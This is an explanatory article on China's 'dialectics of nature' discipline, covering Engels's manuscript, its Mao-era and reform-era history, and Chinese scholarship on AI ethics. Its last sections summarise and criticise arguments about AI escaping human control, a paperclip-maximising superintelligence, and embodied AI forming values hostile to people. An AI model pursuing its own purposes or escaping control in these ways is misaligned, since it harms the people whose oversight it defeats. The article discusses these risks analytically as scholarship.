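# The Dialectics of Nature and AI Ethics in China

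## What is the dialectics of nature, and how did it become a discipline in China?

The dialectics of nature (自然辩证法) is the Marxist study of nature, science and technology. It takes its name from a manuscript that Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, began in 1873 and never finished. In China the phrase also names an academic discipline with its own national society, journals and graduate programmes. Since the late 1980s Chinese universities have officially called this discipline the philosophy of science and technology, often with "(dialectics of nature)" after it. A scholar can work in the discipline without using Engels's dialectics.

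Dialectical materialism is the Marxist doctrine that the world is material and develops through internal contradictions according to general laws. Historical materialism is Marx's view that the way a society organises production shapes its other institutions and how it uses technology. In Marxist terms, a society's mode of production, such as capitalism or socialism, consists of its productive forces and its relations of ownership and work. Engels's manuscript mostly concerns dialectical materialism, but its essay on labour ends with historical materialism.

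### Engels's manuscript

Engels described his plan in a letter to Marx of 30 May 1873. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he wrote that the German philosopher Hegel had mistakenly imposed the laws of dialectics on nature and history as laws of thought, instead of deriving them from both. Engels wanted to derive them using the science of his day, such as cell theory, the conservation of energy and evolution. He also argued that scientists who rejected philosophy still relied on some philosophy, whether they knew it or not, so they should choose a good one.

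Other work interrupted Engels twice. In 1876 the German Social Democrats asked him to answer Eugen Dühring, a philosopher with a rival socialist system, and the reply took two years. After Marx died in 1883, Engels turned to the unfinished volumes of *Capital*. He left four bundles of paper. In *The Integration of Scientific and Technological Achievements with Dialectical Thought*, an essay for the centenary of their publication, Liu Dachun counts ten essays, 169 notes and fragments, and two outlines.

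When Engels died in 1895, his papers went to the Social Democrats, who printed two of the articles between 1896 and 1898 but left the rest unpublished. Liu Dachun attributes the delay to scepticism in the Second International, the federation of socialist parties. The physicist Leo Arons gave the manuscript a poor report, and in 1924 Albert Einstein found nothing of special interest in it for modern physics or even for the history of physics. David Ryazanov, who directed the Marx-Engels Institute in Moscow, published the whole text in 1925, in German and Russian. Soviet philosophers later built an official doctrine on it, which many Western Marxists rejected. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács had already argued in 1923 that dialectics applies to society and history, and that Engels was wrong to extend it to nature.

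### The three laws

The first law is the transformation of quantity into quality. Engels says that a body changes in quality only when it gains or loses matter or motion (by which he means energy). Water that gains heat, for example, stays liquid up to a certain point and then turns to steam. His favourite examples come from chemistry. In the series CₙH₂ₙ₊₂, which begins with methane (CH₄) and ethane (C₂H₆), each added CH₂ produces a different substance, with gases at the bottom of the series and solids at the top. Dmitri Mendeleyev left a gap in his table of the elements and described the missing element a few years before a French chemist found it and named it gallium. Engels credits this successful prediction to an "unconscious" application of Hegel's law. But Mendeleyev worked from the regularities in his table, and the law alone would not have given him an atomic weight.

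The second law is the interpenetration of opposites, which holds that opposed sides depend on each other and that their conflict drives change. In his notes for *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels gives the example of a magnet, which forms new poles in the middle when someone cuts it in two, so each piece has both a north and a south pole. He also describes evolution as a continual conflict between heredity and adaptation.

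The standard example of the third law, the negation of the negation, is the grain of barley in Engels's *Anti-Dühring*. The grain germinates and ceases to exist as a grain, so the plant negates it. The plant is negated in turn when it ripens and dies, leaving ten, twenty or thirty grains where there was one. Development returns to its starting point at a higher level. Engels finds the same pattern in geology, in the history of property (common land, then private land, then a future common ownership) and in algebra, where negating *a* gives −*a* and multiplying −*a* by itself gives *a*².

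The usual objection is that laws this loose cannot fail a test, and Engels's own examples make that case fairly well. Butane exists in two forms with the same atoms in the same numbers, which looks like a difference of quality without a difference of quantity. Engels counts this as further support, because the number of atoms determines how many arrangements are possible. He admits that either heredity or adaptation can be the "positive" side, with the other as the "negative". Multiplying *a* by *a* also gives *a*² without any negation, but Engels says that this makes no difference.

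Engels predicted that critics who had called the first law mystical would now call it trivial, and he compared them to the character in Molière who has spoken prose all his life without knowing it. Others objected that grinding a grain of barley also negates it, yet nothing develops from that. Engels answered that a dialectical negation must leave the second negation possible, and that how to do this depends on the particular case. This answer saves the law, but one then has to know how barley grows before one can say which negation counts. Engels accepted this limitation. When he calls the process a negation of the negation, he wrote, "I do not say anything concerning the particular process of development". He added that knowing the law does not enable anyone to grow barley.

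Later critics were harsher. The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski sorted the contents of dialectical materialism into truisms, dogmas and nonsense. Karl Popper, who argued that testability is what makes a theory scientific, thought dialectic led to dogmatism and accused Marxist dialecticians of not tolerating criticism. Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic*, replies that Popper's charge is itself dogmatic, because it treats every defence of dialectic as further evidence of dogmatism. This is a fair criticism of how Popper argues, but it does not solve the problem of testing. Engels himself says the laws of dialectic summarise what chemists and botanists have already found. A physicist cannot use such a summary to decide which of two theories is true, but people in China later used it that way.

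### The essay on labour

One of the ten essays, "The Part Played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man", has been influential on its own. Engels argues in it that labour "created man himself". In his account, apes that came to walk upright freed their hands, and generations of work made the hands more skilful, so the hand is both the organ of labour and its product. Working together gave these creatures "something to say to one another", and speech developed. Labour and speech enlarged the brain, which in turn improved both. Labour in the proper sense starts with making tools.

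Much of the biology in Engels's essay is out of date. He thought that children inherit manual skill their parents acquire, and that the apes from which humans descend probably lived on a continent that later sank beneath the Indian Ocean. His order of events has held up better. Liu Dachun points to the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who read the essay as a nineteenth-century forerunner of gene-culture coevolution, the idea that genes and culture shape each other.

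Later Chinese writers use the essay to distinguish people from machines, though Engels was distinguishing people from animals. He thinks animals can plan too. He finds planned action in embryo wherever living protein reacts to a stimulus, and he admires how the fox uses its knowledge of the terrain to escape hunters. For him, the difference is that animals merely use nature and change it by their presence, while humans make it serve their ends. He also complains that once the people who planned work could have others carry it out, people came to credit civilisation to the mind alone.

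The essay then turns to the harmful effects of this mastery. Engels writes that nature "takes its revenge on us" for each human conquest, because the second and third consequences of an action often cancel the first. People who cleared the forests of Mesopotamia and Greece for farmland did not foresee that the land would dry out. Spanish planters in Cuba burned the forest on the hillsides for ash, which fertilised one generation of coffee trees, and the rain then carried off the soil. The inventors of the steam engine did not foresee how far it would overturn society. Science makes such effects easier to foresee, but Engels thinks foresight is not enough. A manufacturer who sells at a profit has no reason to care what happens afterwards, so he concludes that controlling remote effects requires a revolution in the mode of production. Engels had plenty of evidence that people who produce for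 quick returns ignore the long run, but no evidence that a socialist economy would do better, since no such economy yet existed.

### From study groups to a twelve-year plan

Du Weizhi published the first complete Chinese translation of *Dialectics of Nature* in 1932. The Communist Party took up the book at Yan'an, its wartime base in the north-west. From 1940 onward, Party members in Communist-controlled areas formed a Dialectics of Nature Discussion Group and a Natural Science Research Association, and an abridged edition by Xu Teli and the economist Yu Guangyuan became required reading for Party cadres (officials). The subject began in China as political education, before any university taught it as a specialism.

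The dialectics of nature became a discipline in China in 1956, when the Party called on the country to "march toward science". A national planning conference that year adopted a draft research plan for 1956 to 1967. The plan's subtitle, "Philosophical Problems in Mathematics and the Natural Sciences", shows how close the field then was to what other countries called the philosophy of science. According to Liu Baojie's *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (2026), the Institute of Philosophy set up a research group under Yu Guangyuan in June. The institute was then part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and it moved to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences when that body split off in 1977. A bulletin for the field began in October 1956 and had published 515 papers by 1966, despite a gap from 1960 to 1963.

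Engineers took part in the field almost from the start. Early in 1957 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote in the bulletin that dialecticians ought to study the "unscientific" methods, such as inspired guessing, that engineers use to solve practical problems. In 1960 a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology published an article analysing a modular machine tool in terms of its internal contradictions. Mao Zedong liked the article, and the Party's theoretical journal reprinted it. At the field's first national symposium, held in Harbin that year, participants resolved to extend the field from the basic sciences to engineering, agriculture and medicine.

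Gao (2016), in *From dialectics of nature to STS*, treats the dialectics of nature as China's equivalent of Western science studies. One large difference is that it helped shape the state's science policy system, and Gao connects it with the dams, farming projects and nuclear weapons programme of the period.

### The campaign against relativity

Chinese physicists welcomed Einstein's theories in the 1920s almost without dispute. After 1949, Soviet criticism gradually displaced that enthusiasm, and radical ideologues organised attacks on relativity during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Mao's mass campaign against supposed enemies within. In 1968, a study group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made up mostly of bureaucrats, called relativity one of the biggest obstacles to the progress of natural science, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese professor ridiculed over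 attack on Einstein*. Bitter Winter, a partisan religious-freedom magazine, traces part of the campaign against relativity to a Hunan schoolteacher who wanted the academy to ban the theory as contrary to dialectical materialism. Scientists laughed at him until Chen Boda, a close adviser of Mao's, took his side.

The conflict with doctrine is clearest in cosmology. Engels and Lenin held that matter is infinite in time and space. Einstein's theory allows a universe that is finite but has no edge, and since the 1930s, evidence that the universe is expanding has led most astronomers to conclude that it had a beginning. Anyone who treats the infinity of matter as settled must conclude that these astronomers are wrong.

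The discipline's own historians pass over this episode. Liu Dachun's account of the years from 1949 to 1978 covers translations, the plan and the research group, and then moves on to the reform era. Liu Baojie says almost nothing about the years between the machine-tool articles of 1961 and the end of the 1970s. Wang (2007), in *Science and the State in Modern China*, gives a reason that applies to Chinese histories of modern science generally: political restrictions made it prudent to describe institutions and careers and to avoid judging Party policy.

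Outside accounts also have faults. The fullest is *China and Albert Einstein*, by the historian Danian Hu. In a review, Ito (2006) thought the chapter on the Cultural Revolution the best in the book, but found its picture of honest scientists against corrupt politicians somewhat simplistic. Policy also differed from one science to another. Wang notes that Mao, like Stalin, gave nuclear physicists considerable freedom because he needed the bomb, although this protection eventually wore off. The discipline's scholars could also be persecuted. Xu Liangying, a physicist who became an editor and philosopher of science at the academy, lost his position in the purge of 1957, suffered again in the Cultural Revolution and survived a suicide attempt. He then finished translating Einstein's major writings into Chinese.

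### Should philosophy guide science?

After Mao's death the field revived quickly and with unusual prestige. *Science and the Rebuilding of the “Rational Subject” in 1980s China* (2016) describes a "scientific Marxism" based on the dialectics of nature as the dominant intellectual discourse of the period. The China Society for Dialectics of Nature dates from 1981. Three journals appeared around the same time, and most of the discipline's writing on AI now runs through them:

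| Journal | Founded | Present publisher |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法通讯) | 1979 | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| *Studies in Philosophy of Science and Technology* (科学技术哲学研究), at first *Science, Technology and Dialectics* | 1984 | Shanxi University |
| *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法研究) | 1985 | The national society |

The first of these soon became a place to attack the old use of the doctrine. In 1981 it printed an essay in which Xu Liangying blamed the Mao-era assaults on scientific theories on the "pernicious influence of feudalism" and argued that science needs political democracy and academic freedom. The philosopher Zha Ruqiang defended the other side in a 1982 article on how twentieth-century science had enriched the dialectical view of nature, complaining that "some people" doubted the endless divisibility of matter or called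 the universe "finite but unbounded". In ChinaFile's *The Hope for China*, the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and a co-author explain that "some people" was Party code for people up to no good. The book they discuss, by the American China scholar Lyman Miller, shows Zha working on a synthesis of Marxism and modern science that the Party could then enforce as correct. Fang took part in the dispute and left China in 1990 under threat of arrest, so he was writing about Zha as an opponent.

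Zha could appeal to Engels's claim that scientists always follow some philosophy and so need a sound one. Zhong Weiguang, a former Red Guard who had turned to physics in order to refute the dialectics of nature, debated him in 1986. Zhong argued that any one person's view is partial, and that a claim becomes objective only when many observers have tested it independently. He held that no observer is privileged, including a philosopher who knows the classics. Engels's argument doesn't really help Zha. Every physicist may well have philosophical assumptions, but that doesn't mean a philosopher can settle the size of the universe, least of all with laws that leave out the particulars of each case.

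Miller concluded that scientific work itself teaches people to question authority. Wang objects that many Chinese scientists did the same kind of work and opposed Fang and Xu. The discipline was also split. Li Xingmin, an editor at the journal where Zha and Zhong had argued, wrote in 1990 that there is no science without dissent. The older attitude still appears occasionally. In *Chinese professor ridiculed over attack on Einstein*, Lew describes a petroleum engineering professor who believed he had overthrown relativity and that Marxism should correct the mistakes of physics. His nomination for a provincial science prize caused an uproar.

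### A new name and a "big pocket"

In 1987 the education authorities made the dialectics of nature a compulsory Marxist theory course for master's students in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. They also renamed the research specialism "Philosophy of Science and Technology (Dialectics of Nature)", which gave researchers a name that colleagues abroad would recognise, though the course kept the old one. In the 1990s the specialism became established in universities as a second-tier discipline under philosophy.

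By then the field had grown well beyond the philosophy of nature. Liu Dachun describes its strategy as a relaxed and flexible "big pocket" that could hold any subject related to science that had no obvious department. These subjects included systems science, futurology, the "science of science" (the study of how research works), science policy, research management and ethics. The policy made the discipline large and kept its boundaries open. Publication in one of these journals is therefore weak evidence that an author reasons as a Marxist.

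Whether the dialectics of nature flourished or faded in the process depends on what one counts. Liu Dachun sees a comprehensive school on the rise. He reports that about 70 per cent of the field's most cited papers of the past decade are about ecological philosophy, the governance of innovation or complex systems, which he regards as Engels's own concerns. Gao, who follows the ideas more than the institution, describes a gradual decline after Western science and technology studies reached China. The Journal of Dialectics of Nature keeps its old title, but its English subtitle now lists the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural studies of science and technology and does not mention Marxism.

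## How did the discipline come to study AI, and how much of Chinese AI ethics does it hold?

The discipline reached AI mainly through the philosophy of technology, a branch that began with questions about how engineers work and turned seriously to ethics only in the 2000s. Liu Baojie's history covers 70 years of this branch. Liu is a professor at a school of Marxism and holds a state grant to study value-sensitive design in AI, which means building human values into a system from the design stage. He has some reason to see AI as where his field was heading, but the dates and titles in his history are still useful.

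### Engineers' methods

Liu finds 77 papers on science and technology in the discipline's first bulletin, and he traces the philosophy of technology to two short ones from early 1957, one by Qian Xuesen on engineers' guesswork and a one-page note by the philosopher Chen Changshu. Chen pointed out that scientists and engineers want to learn how to know the world, not just to hear that it can be known. He asked philosophers to study how technology relates to theory and how engineers research, design and test things, since mistakes in that work easily cause losses. He expected these philosophers to master at least one science or technology first. As Liu summarises them, both papers are about doing engineering well, and neither discusses ethics.

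The 1960 machine-tool article belongs to the same line of work. Mao wrote to its authors in Harbin asking for more, and the Party's theoretical journal printed their sequel in 1961. One author, Guan Shixu, was still among the field's leaders in the 1990s.

Chen set out a programme for the philosophy of technology in 1983. He defined it as the study of the general laws of transforming nature, said that Marxism should guide it, and listed eight groups of problems. They cover, among other things:

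- how science, technology and production act on each other;
- how economic and social conditions limit technical progress;
- whether to judge a technology by how advanced it is or by how well it suits local conditions, and by what principles to assess and forecast technology;
- how to balance self-reliance against imported technology;
- what social standing engineers have, and how technology, nature and people can fit together.

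Chen also wanted philosophers to consider the military, medical and environmental value of technology as well as its economic value. Still, most of the list seems to reflect the concerns of a country buying foreign machinery and trying to catch up. Liu similarly connects the work that followed with importing technology and refitting factories.

### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions about it. Several European parliaments have offices for this. The German Bundestag's office, which dates from 1990, studies questions from parliamentary committees and reports back to them.

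Chen's list contains only a philosopher's question about what principles an assessor should follow. Liu does not return to this question in his history. He lists 46 volumes in a book series from Northeastern University in Shenyang, and none has technology assessment in its title. The closest are a 2007 book on whether technology can be controlled and a 2013 book that proposes a multi-level model for controlling technological risk. Both present general theories of control, so a legislator could not use them to find out what a particular technology would do.

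So the link between technology assessment and this discipline looks weak. Liu is writing about philosophers and would leave out assessments by ministries or engineering institutes, but such work would not belong to the discipline anyway.

The Chinese state has more recently built a system of ethics review. Wang Shuo (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, describes a national ethics committee for science and technology, with review procedures in universities and research institutes below it. Ethics reviewers normally judge individual projects, whereas a parliamentary office assesses how a whole technology may affect society and advises elected members, who can then debate it in public.

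### Innovation first, ethics later

The first national conference on the philosophy of technology took place in Chengdu in 1985. Northeastern University opened a doctoral programme in 1993, and together with the Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology it formed what Liu calls the Northeastern school. Its members started from the idea of "artificial nature", the part of nature that people have remade, and specialised in technological innovation. Chen's *Introduction to the Philosophy of Technology* (1999) was the first systematic Chinese book on the subject.

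The Northeastern University book series shows roughly when the discipline took up ethics. Five of the ten volumes in its first set, published from 2001 to 2003, are about innovation. Later sets include books, most of them from 2004 to 2007, on alienation, ethical norms for modern technology, the ethics of high technology and American engineering ethics. Liu relates the change to the years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, when conflicts between technology, society and the environment sharpened. The series represents only one university's work, but Liu uses it because no other Chinese series on the subject was as systematic.

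About half of the later volumes introduce foreign work, including that of the American philosophers John Dewey, Andrew Feenberg, Albert Borgmann and Don Ihde. Judging by Liu's account, the school learned a good deal of its ethics from Americans. Liu does not mention Engels's essay on labour, though its warnings about the remote effects of human action would have made it an obvious starting point for a Marxist ethics of technology.

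A second branch, the philosophy of engineering, stayed closer to engineers. Xu and Lyu (2024), in *自然辩证法学科视域中的工程哲学*, date the Chinese field to a 2002 book by Li Bocong. Li treated engineering as a third activity, distinct from science and technology, because scientists discover, inventors invent and engineers build. The Chinese Academy of Engineering helped with societies, books and conferences. Xu and Lyu concede that the discipline had drifted away from scientists and engineers, especially after its change of name, and credit this branch with bringing them back. They also extend engineering ethics to politicians, investors, managers, workers and consumers.

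Liu begins his last period in 2015, when the international Society for Philosophy and Technology met at Northeastern University. He lists 18 topics that Chinese scholars have taken up in response to AI, including moral agents, brain-computer interfaces, data sovereignty and value alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values and intentions). He calls this research original but cites no paper for any of the topics, and he admits in his conclusion that the field lacks innovation in basic theory.

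Over the same years, Liu sees a marked return to Marx, especially to *Capital*, the notebooks on technology and the "Fragment on Machines", a passage on automatic machinery in Marx's drafts. A return implies that many scholars had been working without Marx. Liu quotes two articles as examples, one of them from *Philosophical Research*, a general philosophy journal.

### Who writes about AI in the discipline's main journal

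Liu's route from engineering method to ethics explains only some of the discipline's current AI papers. The Journal of Dialectics of Nature publishes a 128-page issue each month, and many of its recent authors on AI come from outside the discipline.

| Issue | Subject | Author's field and institution |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An alternative to value alignment | Xia Yonghong: philosophy of cognitive science, Beijing Normal University |
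| November 2025 | AI and scientific literacy | Yang Dazhou: political education, School of Marxism, Capital Normal University |
| January 2026 | Ethics of quantum AI | Liu Shen: quantum cognition and neuroscience, Anhui Agricultural University |
| September 2026 | AI and the writing of history | Xiao Fulian and Gao Xi: history of science and technology, Fudan University |

None of these authors lists the philosophy of technology as a speciality. The January 2026 issue included a second paper on AI, *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* (2026), about systems that imitate the dead. A May 2026 paper proposes "reverse value alignment". Its author's grants are for research on students' political education.

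In August 2026 the journal ran a special column on the philosophy of AI and on AI's use in science. One of its papers, *Multidimensional Transformation*, is by Jiang, a specialist in analytic philosophy at Shanxi University, and his doctoral student Li. They argue that philosophers of AI should move from analysing concepts to a philosophy modelled on engineering, one that expects error and works with complex systems. This is close to Qian Xuesen's old request, though Jiang comes to it from the study of Wittgenstein.

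But AI does not dominate the journal. The July 2025 issue leads with papers on open science, wartime hand grenades, a Russian rifle, two copies of Krupp field guns and the theory of reference. The March 2026 issue opens with four papers on memory and one on Anglo-American epistemology. The discipline is still the "big pocket" of the 1990s, and AI is one of its many subjects.

### Counting the papers

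The best available figures on the wider field come from Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University. They cover science and technology ethics (科技伦理), the Chinese umbrella term for research integrity, bioethics, engineering ethics and AI ethics. Wang searched CNKI, China's main database of academic journals, for papers on any of nine topics: science and technology ethics, research integrity, research ethics, technology ethics, AI ethics, data ethics, bioethics, medical ethics and engineering ethics. He counted only papers in journals on China's lists of core publications.

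The search found 7,103 papers up to 2024. About 4,200 appeared from 2019 to 2024, more than 590 each year, which is 1.48 times the roughly 2,900 from all earlier years together. Papers funded by the National Social Science Fund more than tripled compared with the previous two decades or so. Wang relates the surge to a bioethics scandal in 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. In Wang's account, the scandal set off the boom, and AI ethics grew within it.

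The figure of 7,103 does not measure how much AI ethics China produces. Only one of the nine search terms names AI, and two cover medicine and the life sciences, which have large literatures. The search would also miss a paper on algorithmic fairness or value alignment that used none of the nine terms. Wang separately counted core-journal papers on medicine and AI, finding 33 before 2014 and 599 from 2015 to 2023, but he searched only for "medical" and "artificial intelligence", so many of those papers may have nothing to do with ethics.

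Wang also does not divide the papers by discipline. He judges that ethics and the philosophy of science and technology are the two main forces in the field, but gives no count to support this. The judgement is plausible, and Wang knows the field well. But he works in science and technology studies, which is closely related to the discipline, and he published the judgement in one of the discipline's journals. A lawyer or a computer scientist might have reached a different judgement.

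His account of the professional societies gives the judgement some support. The China Society for Dialectics of Nature had a committee on science and technology ethics before the China Ethics Society set one up. The two communities used to have little contact but have begun to merge. Many other societies are now involved as well, and eleven jointly organised a national forum on the subject in 2024.

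### Other homes

Ethics departments are the discipline's closest rivals in AI ethics. In November 2025, Southeast University in Nanjing released Wendao ("asking the way"), a language model for ethics that simulates ethical situations and is meant to turn value principles into measurable engineering standards. The two fields also overlap. Wang Shuo takes his central question, how "we" can live together, from Fan Hao, an ethicist at Southeast, and Wang Jue, of Southeast's School of Humanities, has published on the ethics of precision medicine in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature.

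Other work on AI ethics began outside philosophy. The computer scientist Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped draft the *Beijing AI Principles* of 2019, which universities and technology companies endorsed. Scholars including Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft AI statute in 2024. The research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, issued a report on technology ethics in 2019. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection of essays by Chinese thinkers edited by Bing Song, is a good place to start on Confucian and Buddhist approaches.

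AI ethics work outside the discipline may be growing in importance. A report from Fudan University describes AI ethics in general as becoming less academic and more a matter of law, institutions and engineering. If that is right, counts of journal papers will increasingly overstate the philosophers' share, because they leave out statutes and technical standards.

Even some Marxist writing on AI in China appears outside the journals of the dialectics of nature. Wang Xingfu (2025), who works at Fudan's centre for the study of contemporary Marxism abroad, calls AI the "ether" of the present age in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*. He borrows the term from Marx, who remarked that in every society one kind of production is an ether that determines the weight of everything else. Cugurullo (2026), in *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a Marxian critique of the alignment problem, and its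 Chinese translation appeared in Jishou University's general social science journal.

### Should science and technology ethics be a discipline of its own?

Because the field has so many contributors, some scholars want to turn science and technology ethics into a unified discipline covering governance, education and law. Official policy usually treats it as a branch of applied ethics. Wang Shuo rejects both approaches and wants to keep it an open field in which many disciplines work together.

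Wang objects to the applied-ethics plan because new technology creates problems for each of the standard ethical theories. A consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, cannot predict the long-term effects of editing an embryo's genes. A rule such as respect for life becomes unclear when scientists ask to study embryos beyond the present limit of 14 days. Contracts are hardly fair when one side cannot understand the technology, and virtue ethics assumes a human character that technology may alter. These difficulties are real, but they do not show that ethicists are the wrong people to work on them, since moral philosophers have long argued about uncertainty, unequal knowledge and the limits of rules.

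He argues that a separate discipline is unnecessary and unworkable. He says it is unnecessary because the questions cross so many fields that a single framework would narrow the discussion. But the dialectics of nature kept absorbing new subjects for decades after it became a discipline, which counts against this claim.

The argument that a new discipline of ethics would not work is stronger. Around the turn of the century, Chinese scholars tried to make science and technology studies an independent discipline. They never defined its position clearly, and they met resistance over resources, the evaluation of disciplines and the training of students, so it ended up as an interdisciplinary field. A new discipline of ethics would have to compete for the same things, and Wang's account suggests that it would start with an even vaguer definition. Scholars use "science and technology ethics" for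 the professional honesty of researchers, the risks of particular technologies and the moral order of a whole technological society. Wang warns against letting the term become a "basket" for everything.

In March 2025 the National Social Science Fund added "science, technology and society" as a top-level category for grant applications, with science and technology ethics as one of its main directions. Wang welcomes this as support for work across disciplines. It could also have the opposite effect, because dedicated funding gives scholars a reason to form a separate discipline around the category.

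## What do its scholars argue about AI and its risks?

Scholars in the discipline disagree about whether AI could act against people for reasons of its own. Some think it could not, and see the danger in how people use it. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to have its own purposes, and ask how people could live with it.

### Does the danger come from capitalism?

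Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, uses historical materialism to argue that AI cannot rule people. He teaches at a school of Marxism and starts from practice, the purposeful activity by which people change the world. For him practice is what makes humans human, and he cites Engels's essay on labour in support. AI, he argues, has no practice:

- It only carries out instructions, so it has no purposes.
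- It cannot go beyond its algorithms, so it creates nothing new.
- It does not understand what it is doing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know it was playing Go.
- It has no needs, not even an animal's need for food.

Yuan concludes that AI is a "machine 2.0", which can replace some mental work as well as physical work but cannot surpass people in every respect. Its benefits and dangers therefore come from how people use it. Ownership and a society's values determine that use, and the mode of production determines both.

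He expects capitalism to bring mass unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, a trade in private data, and an elite that upgrades itself with AI and genetic engineering. Rival capitalist states may also combine AI with nuclear weapons, which he thinks is the real reason to fear extinction. Under socialism, he expects workers replaced by AI to gain free time and keep their livelihoods. Risks such as crime would remain, but he considers them smaller and controllable.

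The argument about work is a good one, because whether automation brings shorter hours or layoffs does depend on who owns the machines. But the argument about control doesn't follow. Yuan shows at most that AI is not human, and a system does not have to be human to do something its owner cannot stop. AlphaGo won at Go without knowing it was playing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning everything on Earth into paperclips. The problem would be the same whether the state or a private company owned the machine.

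Ownership could still affect the risk, since a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on testing. But states race each other too, and public ownership does not guarantee foresight. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up. Yuan does not consider such cases, or ask how well his picture of socialism, in which the means of production no longer belong to a few people, fits a country with private AI companies such as Tencent.

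Marxist scholars can take the fear of losing control of AI seriously, as Wang Yaqi (2026) does in *Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era*. She starts from Marx's account of the "system of machinery", in which machines embody a society's general knowledge and capital uses them to dominate workers. Like Yuan, she blames capital for unemployment, but she thinks people now worry less about their jobs than about AI that learns in ways nobody can follow and then escapes control. She admits that Marx judged machinery mainly in economic and class terms. Her remedies for loss of control, such as ethics review, technical standards and value alignment, owe little to his theory.

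Wang Yaqi also mentions a fibrosis drug from Insilico Medicine, for which AI found the target and designed the molecule. The drug had reached Phase 2 trials by the time she wrote, so the claim that AI creates nothing new now looks weak.

### What AI can do and what it should do

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, also see the danger in how AI is used, but they rely more on classical Chinese thought than on Marx. Both teach at Dalian University of Technology, which belongs to the Northeastern school. They argue that people should not build everything that AI makes possible.

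Wang and Zhang's main example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, in which Cook Ding carves an ox so skilfully that the work benefits his body and mind. They imagine a "smart knife" that detects every joint and cuts better than he can. The knife would be expensive to make and repair, drivers would have to bring cattle from far away to the factory that had one, and the cook would lose his craft. The knife does well by what Wang and Zhang call the "small way", which concerns only the worker, the tool and the object, but badly by the "great way", which also considers society, nature, morality and health.

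This argument rests partly on the cost of the knife, which would no longer matter if the knife became cheap. It also rests on the cook's satisfaction, but few people who work in slaughterhouses would recognise themselves in Cook Ding. A better example is the automatic writing brush that they borrow from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham. A child who practises calligraphy learns a skill that earlier generations passed on by hand. A brush that writes beautifully by itself defeats the purpose, however cheap it is, because the child doesn't learn the skill.

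Wang and Zhang propose three checks:

- **Assessment in advance.** Engineers and ethicists should decide together which lines of development may go ahead and which must stop.
- **Governance during development and use.** This includes ethics review, public scrutiny, education and protective design, such as screens that make young readers take breaks.
- **Periodic reflection.** People should keep a "psychological distance" from AI and be ready to live or work without it when necessary.

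They also make the useful point that a product deserves suspicion if it makes money for its supplier while users gain little and must keep handing over data and giving up their right to complain. But they do not say what finding would be serious enough to stop a project, or who could enforce a decision to stop it.

Their assessors would also probably not look for loss of control, because Wang and Zhang treat the idea of AI ruling people as mystification. They say AI imitates the left half of the brain and slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. Intuition and creativity, they say, belong to the right half and the fast System 1, and AI cannot replace them even in principle. This argument is weak because AI researchers often compare neural networks with fast intuition, and a machine would not need a right hemisphere to escape control.

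Other scholars doubt that such checks can work. Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies "knowledge that enables destruction" (致毁知识). He argues in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (2020) that every line of defence against major technological risks has serious holes. His colleague Wang Yanyu applies this argument to strong AI in *人工智能风险研究* (2020). Wang expects ethical constraints and company self-governance to fail, and wants a research specialism devoted to AI risk.

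In *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, Liu Yidong (2024) blames the Western model of developing science for the poor response to AI. He recommends planning for the worst case, so that people can act before they all agree. He combines this with a method for weighing up science and technology that he takes from Liu Dachun, the discipline's historian. Blaming the Western model is a little odd, because dangerous knowledge is just as dangerous in China.

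### Xia Yonghong's value symbiosis

In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia (2025) argues that value alignment cannot succeed with present methods and that a machine able to overcome the limits of those methods would need a different relationship with people. He separates two problems that people often confuse when discussing alignment. Limited AI fails people because it takes their words literally and misses their meaning, while superintelligence might understand them and still follow its own purposes.

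For limited AI, he relies on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers lack common sense. To have it, a machine must acquire the relevant knowledge, much of which is skill that nobody writes down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how to move a patient gently. It must also pick out which knowledge matters at a given moment.

Xia illustrates the difficulty with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb, but both are on the same trolley, so the robot brings out the bomb too. An improved robot can work out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still checking whether moving the trolley will change the colour of the room. A third robot can separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still sorting them when its bomb explodes.

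Dreyfus argues that people avoid this trouble because their bodily needs make some things matter to them. Xia concludes that engineers must build "embodied and enactive" AI, meaning a machine with a fragile body that it must maintain, as an organism does. Such a machine would have a stake in the world and form its own values from the bottom up, but those values might be hostile to people. His solution to the common-sense problem therefore creates an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe.

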